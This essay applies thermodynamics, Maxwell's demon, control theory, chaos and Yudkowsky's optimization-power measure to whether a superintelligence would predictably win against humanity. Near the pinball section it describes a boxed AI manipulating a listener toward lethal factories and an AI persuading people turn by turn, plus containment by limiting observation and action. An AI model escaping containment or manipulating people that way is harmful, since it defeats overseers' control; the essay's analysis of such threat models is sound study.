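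### Counting whole trajectories

Jaynes proposed a way to extend counting to systems that never reach equilibrium. His method, maximum caliber, assigns probabilities to whole trajectories instead of to microstates. The forecaster lists the possible trajectories X, gives each a starting weight g(X), and chooses the probabilities p(X) that maximize

S = −Σ p(X) log [p(X)/g(X)]

while matching whatever averages she knows, such as the average flow of heat. This looks like just what the phrase "almost all paths lead" requires.

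Suppose a walker takes ten steps, each to the left or the right, so she has 1,024 possible paths. A forecaster starts by weighting the paths equally and knows only that, on average, six of her ten steps go right. Maximum caliber then gives each step an independent 60 percent chance of going right. The chance of exactly six steps to the right is 25 percent, and the chance of ten is 0.6 percent.

But suppose the walker picks a direction when she sets out and never turns round, going right on 60 percent of her outings. She also averages six steps to the right, but she never takes exactly six. She takes all ten steps to the right on 60 percent of her outings, a hundred times as often as forecast. The forecaster can correct this by adding the average number of turns, which is zero, to the information she uses, but only if she knows that turning matters.

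Physicists disagree about how widely the method applies. In *Maximum caliber is a general variational principle for nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* (2015), Hazoglou, Walther and colleagues use it to derive the standard laws for systems slightly out of equilibrium, including Onsager's relations between coupled flows such as heat and electric current. They also extend some of these results to systems arbitrarily far from equilibrium. In *Maximum Caliber* (2017), Dixit, Wagoner and colleagues consider it applicable to such systems too, with some limitations. Other physicists have questioned whether it properly handles dissipation, the steady loss of usable energy as heat. *Minimal constraints for Maximum Caliber analysis of dissipative steady state systems* (2019) replies that it does "when given appropriate constraints".

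That reply is a defense of the mathematics, but the forecaster still has to choose the averages, which is the hard part. Far from equilibrium, it is often unclear which ones are appropriate, and leaving one out can make the forecast wrong, as it does for the walker. Maximum caliber also does not supply the missing weights for the possible courses of a war between people and machines.

### An average that almost nobody gets

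Averages over trajectories can also mislead by hiding motion. Across many evenly heated trays of fluid, the clockwise and anticlockwise rolls cancel, so the average shows no movement even though the fluid in every tray is moving.

The physicist Ole Peters makes a similar point about money in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), where he criticizes economists for treating an average over many possible outcomes as though it described what happens to one person over time. His best-known example is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. Average wealth grows by 5 percent a round, because the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the wealth of a player who wins half the time shrinks at a compound rate of about 5 percent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

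For players who start with $100 and stake everything each time, this gives:

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | $1.5 × 10²³ | effectively nothing | 0.01% |

Most of the average comes from a tiny number of very lucky players. After 100 rounds, only about one player in 62,000 has won 71 times or more, and those players account for more than half of the expected total.

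Wealth in this game is not ergodic, since its average over time for one player differs from its average over all players. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) explains that this is because a person's wealth usually grows or shrinks, whereas the systems for which Boltzmann and Maxwell treated the two averages as interchangeable were in equilibrium. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) proposes that people try to do well over time rather than maximize the expected value of their wealth.

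Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticized Peters's work in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, published in *Nature Physics*, where Peters's own paper had appeared. According to Erasmus School of Economics' *Paper by Peter Wakker and Tong Wang published in prestigious journal*, they argue that Peters's theory can't replace economics and that his work rests on "elementary misunderstandings". A post collected by Altmetric, apparently written by one of the three, adds that the theory fits "only a narrow subset of preferences".

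The usual defence of economics is that, since Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, economists have allowed for people who value an extra dollar less as they get richer, and ergodicity is not needed to explain why such people may turn the gamble down. Someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth will refuse it, because the average change in the logarithm is negative. Maximizing long-run growth is equivalent to assuming that everyone has this attitude to risk. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) also interprets Peters as recommending growth-rate maximization, and quotes his acknowledgement that gamblers have known this rule as Kelly's criterion since 1956.

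The dispute is about how people choose, or should choose, and doesn't affect the arithmetic of the gamble. Forecasting from the mean fails for this gamble, but counting sequences works very well. Most sequences of 100 rounds contain close to 50 wins, and nearly all of those leave the player much poorer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses the gamble to introduce the idea that past data may not support predictions about the future. The gamble is an odd example of this, because anyone who recorded a few hundred rounds could learn the odds and predict that almost every player will end up with almost nothing. The paper does warn that the example doesn't generalize to real complex systems.

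### Contests that end

Peters's players never quite reach zero, so they could always recover with a long enough winning streak, but someone who is out of a contest can't. Suppose a gambler bets one coin at a time against a casino with unlimited coins, and wins 51 percent of his bets. He is the stronger side in every round, gaining 0.02 coins on average. If he starts with ten coins, the chance that he eventually goes broke is (0.49/0.51)¹⁰, or 67 percent. If he starts with a hundred, it is under 2 percent.

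The average wealth of many such gamblers keeps rising because the survivors' gains outweigh the others' losses, but it is a poor guide to how any one gambler will do. A forecaster can still predict how a gambler is likely to fare, but needs to know the size of the gambler's reserves as well as the odds. Likewise, an agent that would win most exchanges with its opponent can lose the contest if it starts with few resources and an early defeat eliminates it.

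Elimination also affects how well past contests predict future ones. Suppose many countries each have a 95 percent chance of surviving any one war, independently of the others. Only about 7.7 percent of them will survive fifty wars. The survival rate across all the wars fought is still 95 percent, which correctly forecasts a country's next war but greatly overstates its chance of surviving the next fifty. Every remaining country has survived all fifty of its wars, so someone who looked only at those countries would conclude that wars are safe. The records that would correct this mistake belong to countries that no longer exist.

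## Maxwell's demon: using information to hold a system in an unlikely state

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote to Peter Guthrie Tait about an imaginary being, now called Maxwell's demon, that works a trapdoor between two chambers of gas. The demon lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one chamber heats up, the other cools down, and an engine could run on the temperature difference. By acting on what it knows about the molecules, the demon can bring the gas into a macrostate with very few microstates.

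A trapdoor on a spring can't hold a gas in an unlikely state by itself. The Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski showed that if a door is light enough for one molecule to push open, heat also shakes it, so molecules leak through both ways. The demon succeeds because it looks at each molecule before opening the door. This is *feedback control*, which means choosing each action based on the observed state to reach or keep a target.

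### One molecule in a box

In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reduced the demon's job to one molecule and one yes-or-no question. His engine is a box at a steady temperature T, and it works in four steps:

1. The demon slides a thin wall into the middle of the box, trapping the molecule in the left or right half.
2. It looks to see which half holds the molecule and records the answer in its memory, as 0 for left or 1 for right.
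3. It attaches a weight so that the weight rises as the wall moves towards the empty half. The molecule pushes the wall to the end of the box, and heat from the surroundings replaces the energy it spends.
4. It sets its memory back to 0, ready for the next cycle.

De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, calculate the work done in the third step. One molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. As its space grows from V/2 to V, it does an amount of work

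W = ∫ (kT/V′) dV′ = kT ln V − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2.

At 300 K (27 °C) this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, enough to lift a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram by 0.3 micrometres. The figure is an average because a single molecule pushes unevenly, but many of these engines working together would deliver it smoothly.

If the engine could stop after the third step, it would break the second law, because it would have turned heat from surroundings at a single temperature entirely into work. A ship with such an engine could run on heat from the sea.

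### Where the demon pays

Szilard suspected that the measurement must create enough entropy to make up for this. In the 1950s Leon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor tried to show how. They argued that the demon needs a lamp to see the molecule, and that a lamp that stands out against the glow of the warm box creates enough entropy to keep the second law from being violated. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues consider Brillouin's argument circular, because it relies on a law of radiation that physicists derive from the second law.

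Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, looked at the memory instead. In 1961 he argued that resetting a memory must release heat, and his colleague Charles Bennett later used this to explain the demon. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the reasoning. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. After the reset it certainly holds 0, so its entropy is zero. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of heat. Under this limit, called *Landauer's principle*, the least work needed for the fourth step equals the most work the demon can gain in the third.

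Measurement can be done without releasing heat because it need not merge any states. Before the demon looks, its memory holds 0 and the molecule is on the left or the right. Afterwards there are still two possibilities, "left, 0" and "right, 1", so the process can be reversed. A reset turns both 0 and 1 into 0, so the result doesn't show which one was there. Under Liouville's theorem, two regions of phase space can't fit into the volume of one, so the missing distinction has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The demon could clear its memory without releasing heat by undoing the measurement before the molecule expands, but then it would no longer know where to attach the weight.

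The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton object that the erasure argument uses the second law to derive the minimum entropy increase from erasure, and then uses that increase to defend the second law. *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) reports their complaint that nobody has given an independent general proof. Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, considers this the objection "of greatest merit". Others still attribute the demon's failure to measurement, as in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025). According to Bub's *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, the two positions agree on the minimum entropy increase but disagree about whether it occurs during measurement or erasure.

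A demon could refreeze the ten grams of meltwater by sending its heat back into the hot water at 350 K. Total entropy would have to fall by 2.69 J/K, which takes at least 2.8 × 10²³ bits of information, nearly one for every molecule. Erasing those bits at 350 K takes at least 940 joules of work. A perfect heat pump moving the same heat between the same two temperatures would also need 940 joules, so knowing about individual molecules gives the demon another way to make ice but doesn't reduce the minimum work.

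### A staircase, a memory and an electron

Szilard's version of the demon remained a thought experiment for about eighty years, until Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) built a device of that type, described in *Information heat engine*. They attached a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to glass at a single point so that the pair could only rotate. An electric field made the rotation like climbing or descending a spiral staircase, with steps about as high as the energy of thermal jostling. Left alone, the pair jumped both up and down the steps, but mostly down.

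Every 44 milliseconds a camera measured the pair's angle. If the pair was in a chosen region, which happened in about 6 percent of cycles, a computer shifted the hills and valleys of the field so that the pair would settle one step higher. This is like putting a block behind someone who has just stumbled up a stair. When the computer responded within 1.1 milliseconds, the pair climbed, gaining on average 0.062 kT a cycle more than the work the field did on it. The measurement supplied 0.32 bits a cycle, which could yield at most 0.22 kT, so the device converted 28 percent of that maximum into usable energy. When the computer responded too late, the pair had already left the chosen region, and the same switching moved it down.

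This did not violate the second law, because the camera and computer used far more energy than the beads gained. Later devices wasted less of the information. *Lossless Brownian information engine* (2018) reports that its engine converted 98.5 percent of the information into work, not counting information it had no way to use.

Bérut and colleagues tested the other half of the account, the energy needed to reset the memory. Their 2015 paper gives a fuller report of an experiment first published in 2012. They held a glass bead two micrometres across in water with a laser that switched rapidly between two positions, creating two wells. The left well stood for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the memory, they lowered the barrier between the wells, dragged water past the bead to push it left, and raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure wherever the bead had started.

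They repeated each version a few hundred times and found that slower erasures released less heat. Their fitted curve gives about 1.5 kT for a ten-second push and 0.9 kT for a forty-second one. When they also fitted the level at which the curve flattens out, they got 0.72 kT, compared with Landauer's limit of 0.693 kT. Each measurement had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT. Landauer's principle limits only the average heat released, and some individual erasures released less than the limit, or even absorbed heat, because a random kick moved the bead the right way.

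This result is less clean than it sounds, because Bérut and colleagues averaged only the runs in which the bead ended in the correct well. In one weak, slow version, it did so only about 80 percent of the time, and the successful runs released an average of 0.59 kT, which is below the limit for a fully reliable erasure. The limit for an erasure this unreliable is only 0.19 kT, and the average over all the runs was 0.26 kT. The main fit uses only versions that worked at least 95 percent of the time, for which averaging only the successful runs is reasonable. A different experiment, described in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), moved charge through a resistor without erasing anything and released much less than kT ln 2, as Landauer's account requires.

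Koski, Maisi and colleagues came closest to Szilard's original design in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014). Instead of a box, they used two tiny metal islands, cooled to a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, with one extra electron that could hop between them. A transistor detected which island the electron was on. They then quickly changed the voltage to trap it there, and slowly returned the voltage to its starting value, which let the electron absorb heat and do work.

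Koski and colleagues gained an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 per cycle over 2,944 cycles. Cycles in which the trap closed correctly gained about 0.9 kT ln 2, and the rest lost energy because an error in the measurement or the response put the electron in a high-energy state. They calculated that if they set the trap without measuring, they would guess right half the time and lose an average of 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle, about twice the average gain with measurement.

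### What a bit can buy

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, extend this accounting from molecules to any system that someone tries to control. They use entropy in the information theorist's sense, as uncertainty about the state. Their bound is

ΔH(feedback) ≤ ΔH(no feedback) + I.

The left side is how much a controller that observes the system can lower the system's entropy. The first term on the right is the most a controller could lower it without observing the system, and I is the number of bits the observation supplies about the system. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller lower the entropy by at most one extra bit.

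Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a single switch that is equally likely to be on or off, which a controller may flip or leave alone. If she can't see the switch, she can't make its final position any more certain. If she looks, she gains one bit and can make sure the switch ends up on, which removes one bit of uncertainty. The woman who turned tails into heads was doing this with coins. If she had started with ten unseen coins, she would have needed all ten bits to be sure of ten heads.

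Some controllers can create order without measuring the system. Bérut's procedure pushes the bead into the left well wherever it starts, and a freezer turns water to ice without any information about the molecules. These controllers belong in the "no feedback" term, and they have to release heat into their surroundings. A controller needs information about the system when its available actions, like flipping a switch, only rearrange the possibilities instead of merging them.

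Information matters even more when errors grow. Suppose someone is balancing a system whose error, its signed distance from the target, doubles at every step without correction. If x is the current error and u is the correction, the next error is 2x − u. At the start she knows only that the error is between −1 and 1. If she does nothing, it could be between −2 and 2 after one step and between −1,024 and 1,024 after ten.

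Now suppose she receives one bit at each step that tells her whether the error is positive or negative. If it is positive, x lies between 0 and 1, so 2x lies between 0 and 2, and subtracting 1 brings the error back to between −1 and 1. If it is negative, she adds 1 instead. One bit per step is enough to keep the error within that range, even though she never learns its size.

With less information she can't keep up, however clever she is. One bit divides the possible errors into two groups, and one of them must cover at least half the original range. The next doubling stretches that half back to the full width, so any step without a bit leaves the possible range twice as wide. This table gives the smallest error she can guarantee when she starts with an error of at most 1:

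| Bits received per step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| ½ (one every other step) | 32 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

If an error grows by a factor of a at each step, the controller needs at least log₂ a bits of information per step to contain it. *Control Capacity* (2017) illustrates this by writing the error in binary. Each doubling moves every digit up one place, so digits that were too small to matter keep moving into places where they do, and the controller has to know each digit in time to cancel it.

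Random disturbances make the error slightly harder to control. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that one bit a step is still enough if the error grows by a factor of less than two. If it grows by half at each step and no disturbance is larger than B, the controller can eventually hold it within 4B. If occasional disturbances can be any size, she uses some of her bits to check whether the error has left the expected range, and if it has, she searches wider and wider ranges until she finds it. If the error exactly doubles at each step, she needs three possible messages a step instead of two.

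Even perfect information can't keep an error small if the correction is too weak. If the error doubles at each step and the controller can then subtract at most 0.8, an error of 1 grows to 1.2, then 1.6, then 2.4, then 4.0. Delay causes a similar problem, because an error that she could cancel immediately with a push of 1 requires a push of 1,024 ten steps later.

### What the second law leaves open

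The second law allows a demon to hold a gas, a bead or an electron in an unlikely state as long as something else absorbs the entropy, but it doesn't predict whether any demon will do so. Toyabe's beads obeyed the second law both when they climbed and when they fell, and the two cases differed only in how quickly the computer responded. To predict that the beads would climb, a forecaster would need to know that the camera could see them, the field was strong enough to move them, the computer was fast enough, and the electricity was on.

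The forecaster also needs to know the controller's target. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control, but acknowledge that control takes more. Ten tails have the same entropy as ten heads, so a controller can use ten bits with perfect efficiency and still produce ten tails when her employer wanted ten heads. Scoring the result in bits of improbability, as some writers on AI propose, measures how unlikely it was but doesn't explain why anyone should have expected it. The bound also doesn't cover controllers that improve with practice. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd leave memory, learning and adaptation to later work.

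Maxwell's demon supports the modest reading of the ice cube analogy for a contest between a superintelligence and humanity, and undermines the strong one. An agent can reliably bring about an outcome that would otherwise almost never happen, and we can predict that outcome without foreseeing the agent's individual moves. But confidence in that prediction has to come from evidence outside statistical mechanics about what the agent can observe and do, including how much energy it can command, and about its opponents' ability to interfere.

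### Superintelligence as perpetual motion

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, uses the same physics to argue the opposite. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), he imagines the car makers of 1925 investing heavily in a race to build a car that needs no fuel. He thinks the billions now going into superintelligence may be the modern equivalent, and he has "no doubt" that its promise is just as silly. In a footnote, he narrows his target to a "superintelligence singularity", usually understood as a runaway process in which machines keep improving themselves.

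Lawrence expects a limit because of Maxwell's demon. If even an imaginary intelligence can't make decisions without increasing entropy, perhaps a law like the second one governs intelligence in general. He began looking for such a law in *The Inaccessible Game* (2025), a mathematical model of a system that no outside observer can get information about. In the model, the uncertainty about each part stays fixed while the parts become less correlated, so the entropy of the whole rises as fast as the rules allow. *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (2026) develops the model further and addresses a difficulty about how such a game could start. Lawrence says the framework yields an equivalent of Landauer's principle, but that the work is "clearly still a long way from its destination".

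The comparison with perpetual motion is only an analogy. A fuelless car is impossible because it would do work with no source of energy, whereas AI systems run on electricity and release plenty of heat. The limit set by Landauer's principle is also far above human ability. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) collects estimates of how much computing the human brain does. If the brain worked at Landauer's limit, its energy would be enough for 10²² to 10²³ operations a second, but estimates based on its neurons and their connections range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷. These figures are rough, and an operation is not the same as an erased bit. Even so, by these figures the limit would allow a machine with the brain's power supply to do at least 100,000 times as much computing.

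Lawrence has a better case against unlimited self-improvement. Finite energy allows only finite computing, so no machine can improve forever by using more and more of it. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't need unlimited improvement, since a machine could meet their definition of superintelligence while still far below any physical limit. Our confidence that perpetual motion is impossible rests, as Goldstein says of Boltzmann, on an explanation of why it can't work. Lawrence hasn't yet given one for superintelligence, so he claims the second law's certainty without the explanation that supports it, as do people who treat an AI's victory as no less certain than ice melting.

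### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts bases a more specific argument on chaos. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues in general terms that some uncertainty always remains and that chaos makes it grow exponentially, so even an unlimited intelligence can't predict or plan in detail for long.

AI Impacts uses a simplified game of pinball as its example. A ball moves without friction among three round posts, each two centimetres in radius and at least five centimetres from the others, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between them for as long as possible. Each bounce off a curved post multiplies any error in the ball's path by at least 2L/R, where L is the gap between posts and R is their radius. Here that factor is five. If the error starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about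 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a post, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one.

Better instruments help very little. A player who can place the ball to within a micrometre can predict about six bounces, and improving her aim a thousandfold, to a nanometre, adds only about four more. This shows that some sequences of events can't be planned from a single starting push, however intelligent the planner is.

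However, the twelve-bounce limit applies to a player who launches the ball and never touches it again. Suppose instead that she may nudge the ball after every bounce, and a camera measures its path to within a tenth of a millimetre. By the next post the error has grown to about half a millimetre, which is small compared with a two-centimetre radius, and she measures and corrects it again. She never has to predict thirteen bounces ahead, so the limit no longer applies. Controlling an error that grows fivefold per bounce takes at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce, and an ordinary camera supplies far more than that.

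Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to chaotic systems of this kind. They discuss a method that uses small, well-timed adjustments to hold such a system near a chosen state, and show that the controller needs at least as many bits of information per step as the chaos generates. Chaos can also make the necessary adjustments smaller, because it magnifies deliberate pushes as well as accidental ones.

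AI Impacts concedes much of this. It writes in its page on pinball that professional players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for shots that avoid the chaotic parts of the board. It also says that faster reactions would give a machine an advantage, and that people could partly control the weather by adjusting what they do every day, although nobody can forecast it in detail beyond about ten days. It considers it "unlikely to be true" that humans helped by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. Chaos limits both sides in a contest, so it can narrow the gap between them, but it doesn't show that the gap is small.

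Feedback can't rescue a plan that depends on one early action and no later contact. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI sealed in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, and a long chain of consequences ends in factories that kill everyone. The AI couldn't foresee that chain, and from inside its box it couldn't see it going wrong or correct it. People who want to contain an AI therefore have good reason to restrict what it can observe and how often it can act.

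Persuasion is a harder case. AI Impacts estimates that chaos in networks of neurons makes their detailed activity unpredictable in less than a second, so an AI could not rehearse an hour's conversation with a simulated copy of someone and rely on the real person to respond the same way. A salesman can't predict an hour of conversation either, but he listens to each answer before deciding what to say next. An AI could do the same for as long as the person kept talking to it.

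## Measuring an optimizer by counting outcomes

The player who turns over every tail keeps ten coins in a state that chance would produce once in 1,024 tries. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky uses this kind of improbability to measure an optimizer's power. He ranks the possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences, counts those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divides by the total number of outcomes. The negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction is the optimizer's power in bits. An optimizer that achieves the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and 2/8 is 1/4. A score of 20 bits means that only about one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved.

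Plain counting gives every outcome the same weight, even one that would hardly ever happen on its own. Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), therefore allows for weights that describe how likely each outcome would be with no optimizer around. These weights are the *default distribution*, and the *optimization power* of an outcome x becomes

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, without the optimizer).

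Suppose a robot tidies a messy room. Its owner thinks that without the robot, the chance of the room ending up tidy would have been 1 in 2,048. The robot scores log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits.

For someone who wants heads, with fair tosses as the default, the ten coins give these scores:

| Heads | Sequences at least as good | Optimization power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 |
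| 7 | 176 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 386 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 |

Each score is the entropy of all 1,024 sequences (10 bits) minus the entropy of the set of sequences at least as good as the result being scored, so a smaller set gives a higher score.

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems, and he treats the measure as an ideal to approximate. For example, a Toyota Corolla contains about 10²⁹ atoms, and only a tiny share of their possible arrangements would be any sort of vehicle, but no one can count those arrangements.

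### Where the disorder goes

*Measuring Optimization Power* links the score to the second law of thermodynamics with the example of a switch. The world's survival depends on the switch's position, and nobody knows whether it is set to 1 or 0. Forcing it to 1 removes one bit of uncertainty and moves the entropy elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that escapes into space. People care about the switch but not the photon, so the part of the universe they care about is now more orderly. Yudkowsky thinks this is "pretty much what life is all about".

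Daniel C and Aram Ebtekar, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), list releasing waste heat as one of three ways an agent can do this. Yudkowsky adds that an agent that cared about every photon as much as about the switch would have nowhere to put the disorder, so the second law would make optimization impossible. As with Maxwell's demon, this shows how an optimizer can succeed but not which optimizers will.

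The example also shows that a score in bits means little by itself. Saving the world scores 1 bit here, because the switch had an even chance of being on 1 anyway. Without a freezer, turning ten grams of meltwater to ice in a kitchen at 293 K would require total entropy to fall by about 0.83 J/K, so a freezer that does this scores about 9 × 10²² bits. Its score is so much higher because its outcomes are arrangements of molecules, whereas the switch has only two positions. The scores of two optimizers are comparable only if they use the same set of outcomes and the same default distribution.

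### Why a high score is not a forecast

A high score means that the outcome is improbable if all possible outcomes are counted as equally likely, so predicting it requires separate evidence that the optimizer can bring it about. The winner of a lottery with six numbers out of 49 scores 23.7 bits, more than twice the robot's score, but that score is no reason to expect her to win again.

We can also score an action before we know its result, by averaging over its possible outcomes. If the robot tidies the room half the time and otherwise leaves it untidy, it scores 11 bits on half its attempts and none on the rest, an average of 5.5 bits. But to calculate this average, we already need a forecast of how often the robot will succeed, which here is the 50 percent success rate.

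This measure can easily become circular in a contest. Suppose one player wants heads, another wants tails, and they finish with eight heads in ten tosses. Measured against fair tosses, the first player scores 4.2 bits and the second scores 0.02. In a zero-sum game, at most one side can score more than 1 bit, because every possible outcome is at least as good as the actual one for at least one side. "The side with more optimization power wins" is therefore true by definition if we calculate power from the result. It becomes a forecast only if we measure power in earlier contests and have some reason to think the next one will resemble them.

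Yudkowsky requires more than the score. An observer uses some of her evidence to infer what the optimizer wants and more to infer how powerful it is, then predicts what it will achieve. Her predictions have to be good enough to justify the extra assumptions, which he calls making "an epistemic profit". A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because we can predict its flips just as well from "it always lands heads" as from "it wants to land heads". Talk of goals is useful when we can't follow a system's intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final result, even after disturbing the system. This account is the modest reading of the ice cube, with its conditions stated.

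A commenter on *Optimization* objected that any behaviour could be optimizing some preference. Thirty coin flips that look random might be exactly the sequence somebody wanted. Yudkowsky replied that most things we call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, and that optimizers of the same kind often have similar preferences. He thinks expecting preferences to be stable would be enough even for dealing with aliens. But we would still have to watch the aliens for a while, and the forecast in his and Soares's book is about machines that nobody has been able to watch yet.

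Another commenter found a mistake in how Yudkowsky uses the score as evidence. Yudkowsky writes that a highly optimized result is strong evidence of an optimizer because it would be surprising without one. The commenter pointed out that we also need to know how likely the result would be with an optimizer. If every optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none is present, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 times.

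### What would have happened otherwise

Much of the later criticism, on the forum LessWrong, concerns the default distribution. With plain counting, anyone can raise a score by adding to the list of outcomes. Suppose we add 1,016 impossible outcomes, such as violations of the laws of physics, to the original eight and rank them all last. The second-best result is then second out of 1,024 and scores 9 bits instead of 2. A default distribution solves this by giving the impossible outcomes a probability of zero, which brings the score back to 2 bits.

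The score still depends on how finely we divide the outcomes we care about. Suppose the robot's owner also likes her books in alphabetical order, and half of all tidy rooms would have them that way by default. The robot now scores 12 bits if it orders the books and still scores 11 if it doesn't. A robot that orders them could therefore score either 11 or 12 bits for the same work, depending on whether we count the order of the books.

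Some critics think that a measure based on probabilities describes the observer more than the optimizer. If the observer were sure that the robot would tidy the room, the result would not surprise her, so the robot might seem to have stopped optimizing. Defenders reply that the relevant probability is that the room would be tidy *without* the robot. The more certain she is that it would have stayed untidy, the higher the robot scores. This answers the objection as stated, but if she knew exactly what would have happened without the robot, she would give a tidy room a probability of zero, and the score would be infinite.

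The defenders also suggest setting up the same messy room many times, with and without the robot, and recording what happens. This experiment needs no imagined worlds and would work for rooms, although estimating a chance of 1 in 2,048 would take thousands of rooms without the robot. No one can run the equivalent experiment for a war between people and a superintelligence.

Critics answer that working out the default is most of the problem. It is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert, so a hungry person's score depends heavily on where she is. The same problem arises with two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores an enormous number of bits if the default is a world with nobody to press either button, but only 1 bit if the default is someone pressing one of the two at random.

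An opponent makes the choice of default even more important. Five heads out of ten scores only 0.7 bits if the default is fair tosses. But suppose that, without the player who wants heads, her opponent would leave each coin showing tails 99 percent of the time. The chance of five or more heads would then be about 1 in 41 million, and the same result would score 25 bits. To choose this default, we need to know how good the opponent is, which is a large part of what the measure was meant to help us find out.

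### Rankings, effort and money

The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so coming second out of three scores 0.58 bits whether second place is nearly as good as first or barely better than last. An alternative is to weight each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one, and base the score on the share of the default total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. In a room that can only be tidy or untidy, all of the total comes from tidiness, so the robot scores 0 bits for a perfect job. If we add a third outcome with zero probability, such as the house burning down, and make it as much worse than untidiness as untidiness is worse than tidiness, the robot scores 10 bits for the same job.

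John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, found a neater connection between preferences and bits. He converts the value u(x) of each outcome into a probability proportional to 2 to the power u(x), and shows that raising the average value of outcomes is the same as shortening their average description in a code built from those probabilities. Each extra unit of value shortens the description by one bit. But the unit is arbitrary, and halving it would double every score, so the equivalence doesn't provide an absolute scale of power.

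The score also doesn't account for how difficult the search was. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared a landscape that has one hill with a landscape of the same size that has many. Walking uphill leads to the highest point on the first, but on the second it usually ends on a minor hill. If the two highest points are equally small targets, reaching either one earns the same score. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring results and not effort, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search can be trivial for another. That is a reasonable choice for a measure of results, but it means a high score on one landscape may be weak evidence of how well the optimizer will do on the next.

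Other commenters complained that the measure ignores time and the number of attempts, so trying everything usually scores best. *Optimization* had already suggested dividing the score by the resources used, and Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because it needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms. Another commenter noted that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. The source of a side's advantage, whether intelligence or money, may not matter for predicting a fight, as long as the forecaster knows which it is and whether the side will still have it when the fight starts.

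### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint avoids the default distribution by looking at how a system responds when disturbed. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, its "basin of attraction", into a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. For example, a building crew, its site and its materials together form an optimizing system, because the crew rebuilds a wall if someone knocks it down. A tree is also an optimizing system, although no one can point to a part of it that does the optimizing. Balls bouncing around a billiard table are not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

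Flint's definition handles a case that Daniel Filan had raised against earlier definitions. A bottle cap keeps all the water in a bottle, which would be improbable without the cap, so Yudkowsky's measure might seem to count the cap as an optimizer. Flint's definition excludes it because water that has escaped does not tend to return.

Robustness is more useful than improbability for forecasting, but it is easy to overestimate. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess. With his settings, if we overwrite the guess while the program is running, it reliably reaches the right answer only when the new number is positive and below about 15.9, although he writes that any number will work. If we overwrite the guess with −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two. If we overwrite it with 30, each adjustment overshoots by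 more than the last and the guess grows without limit.

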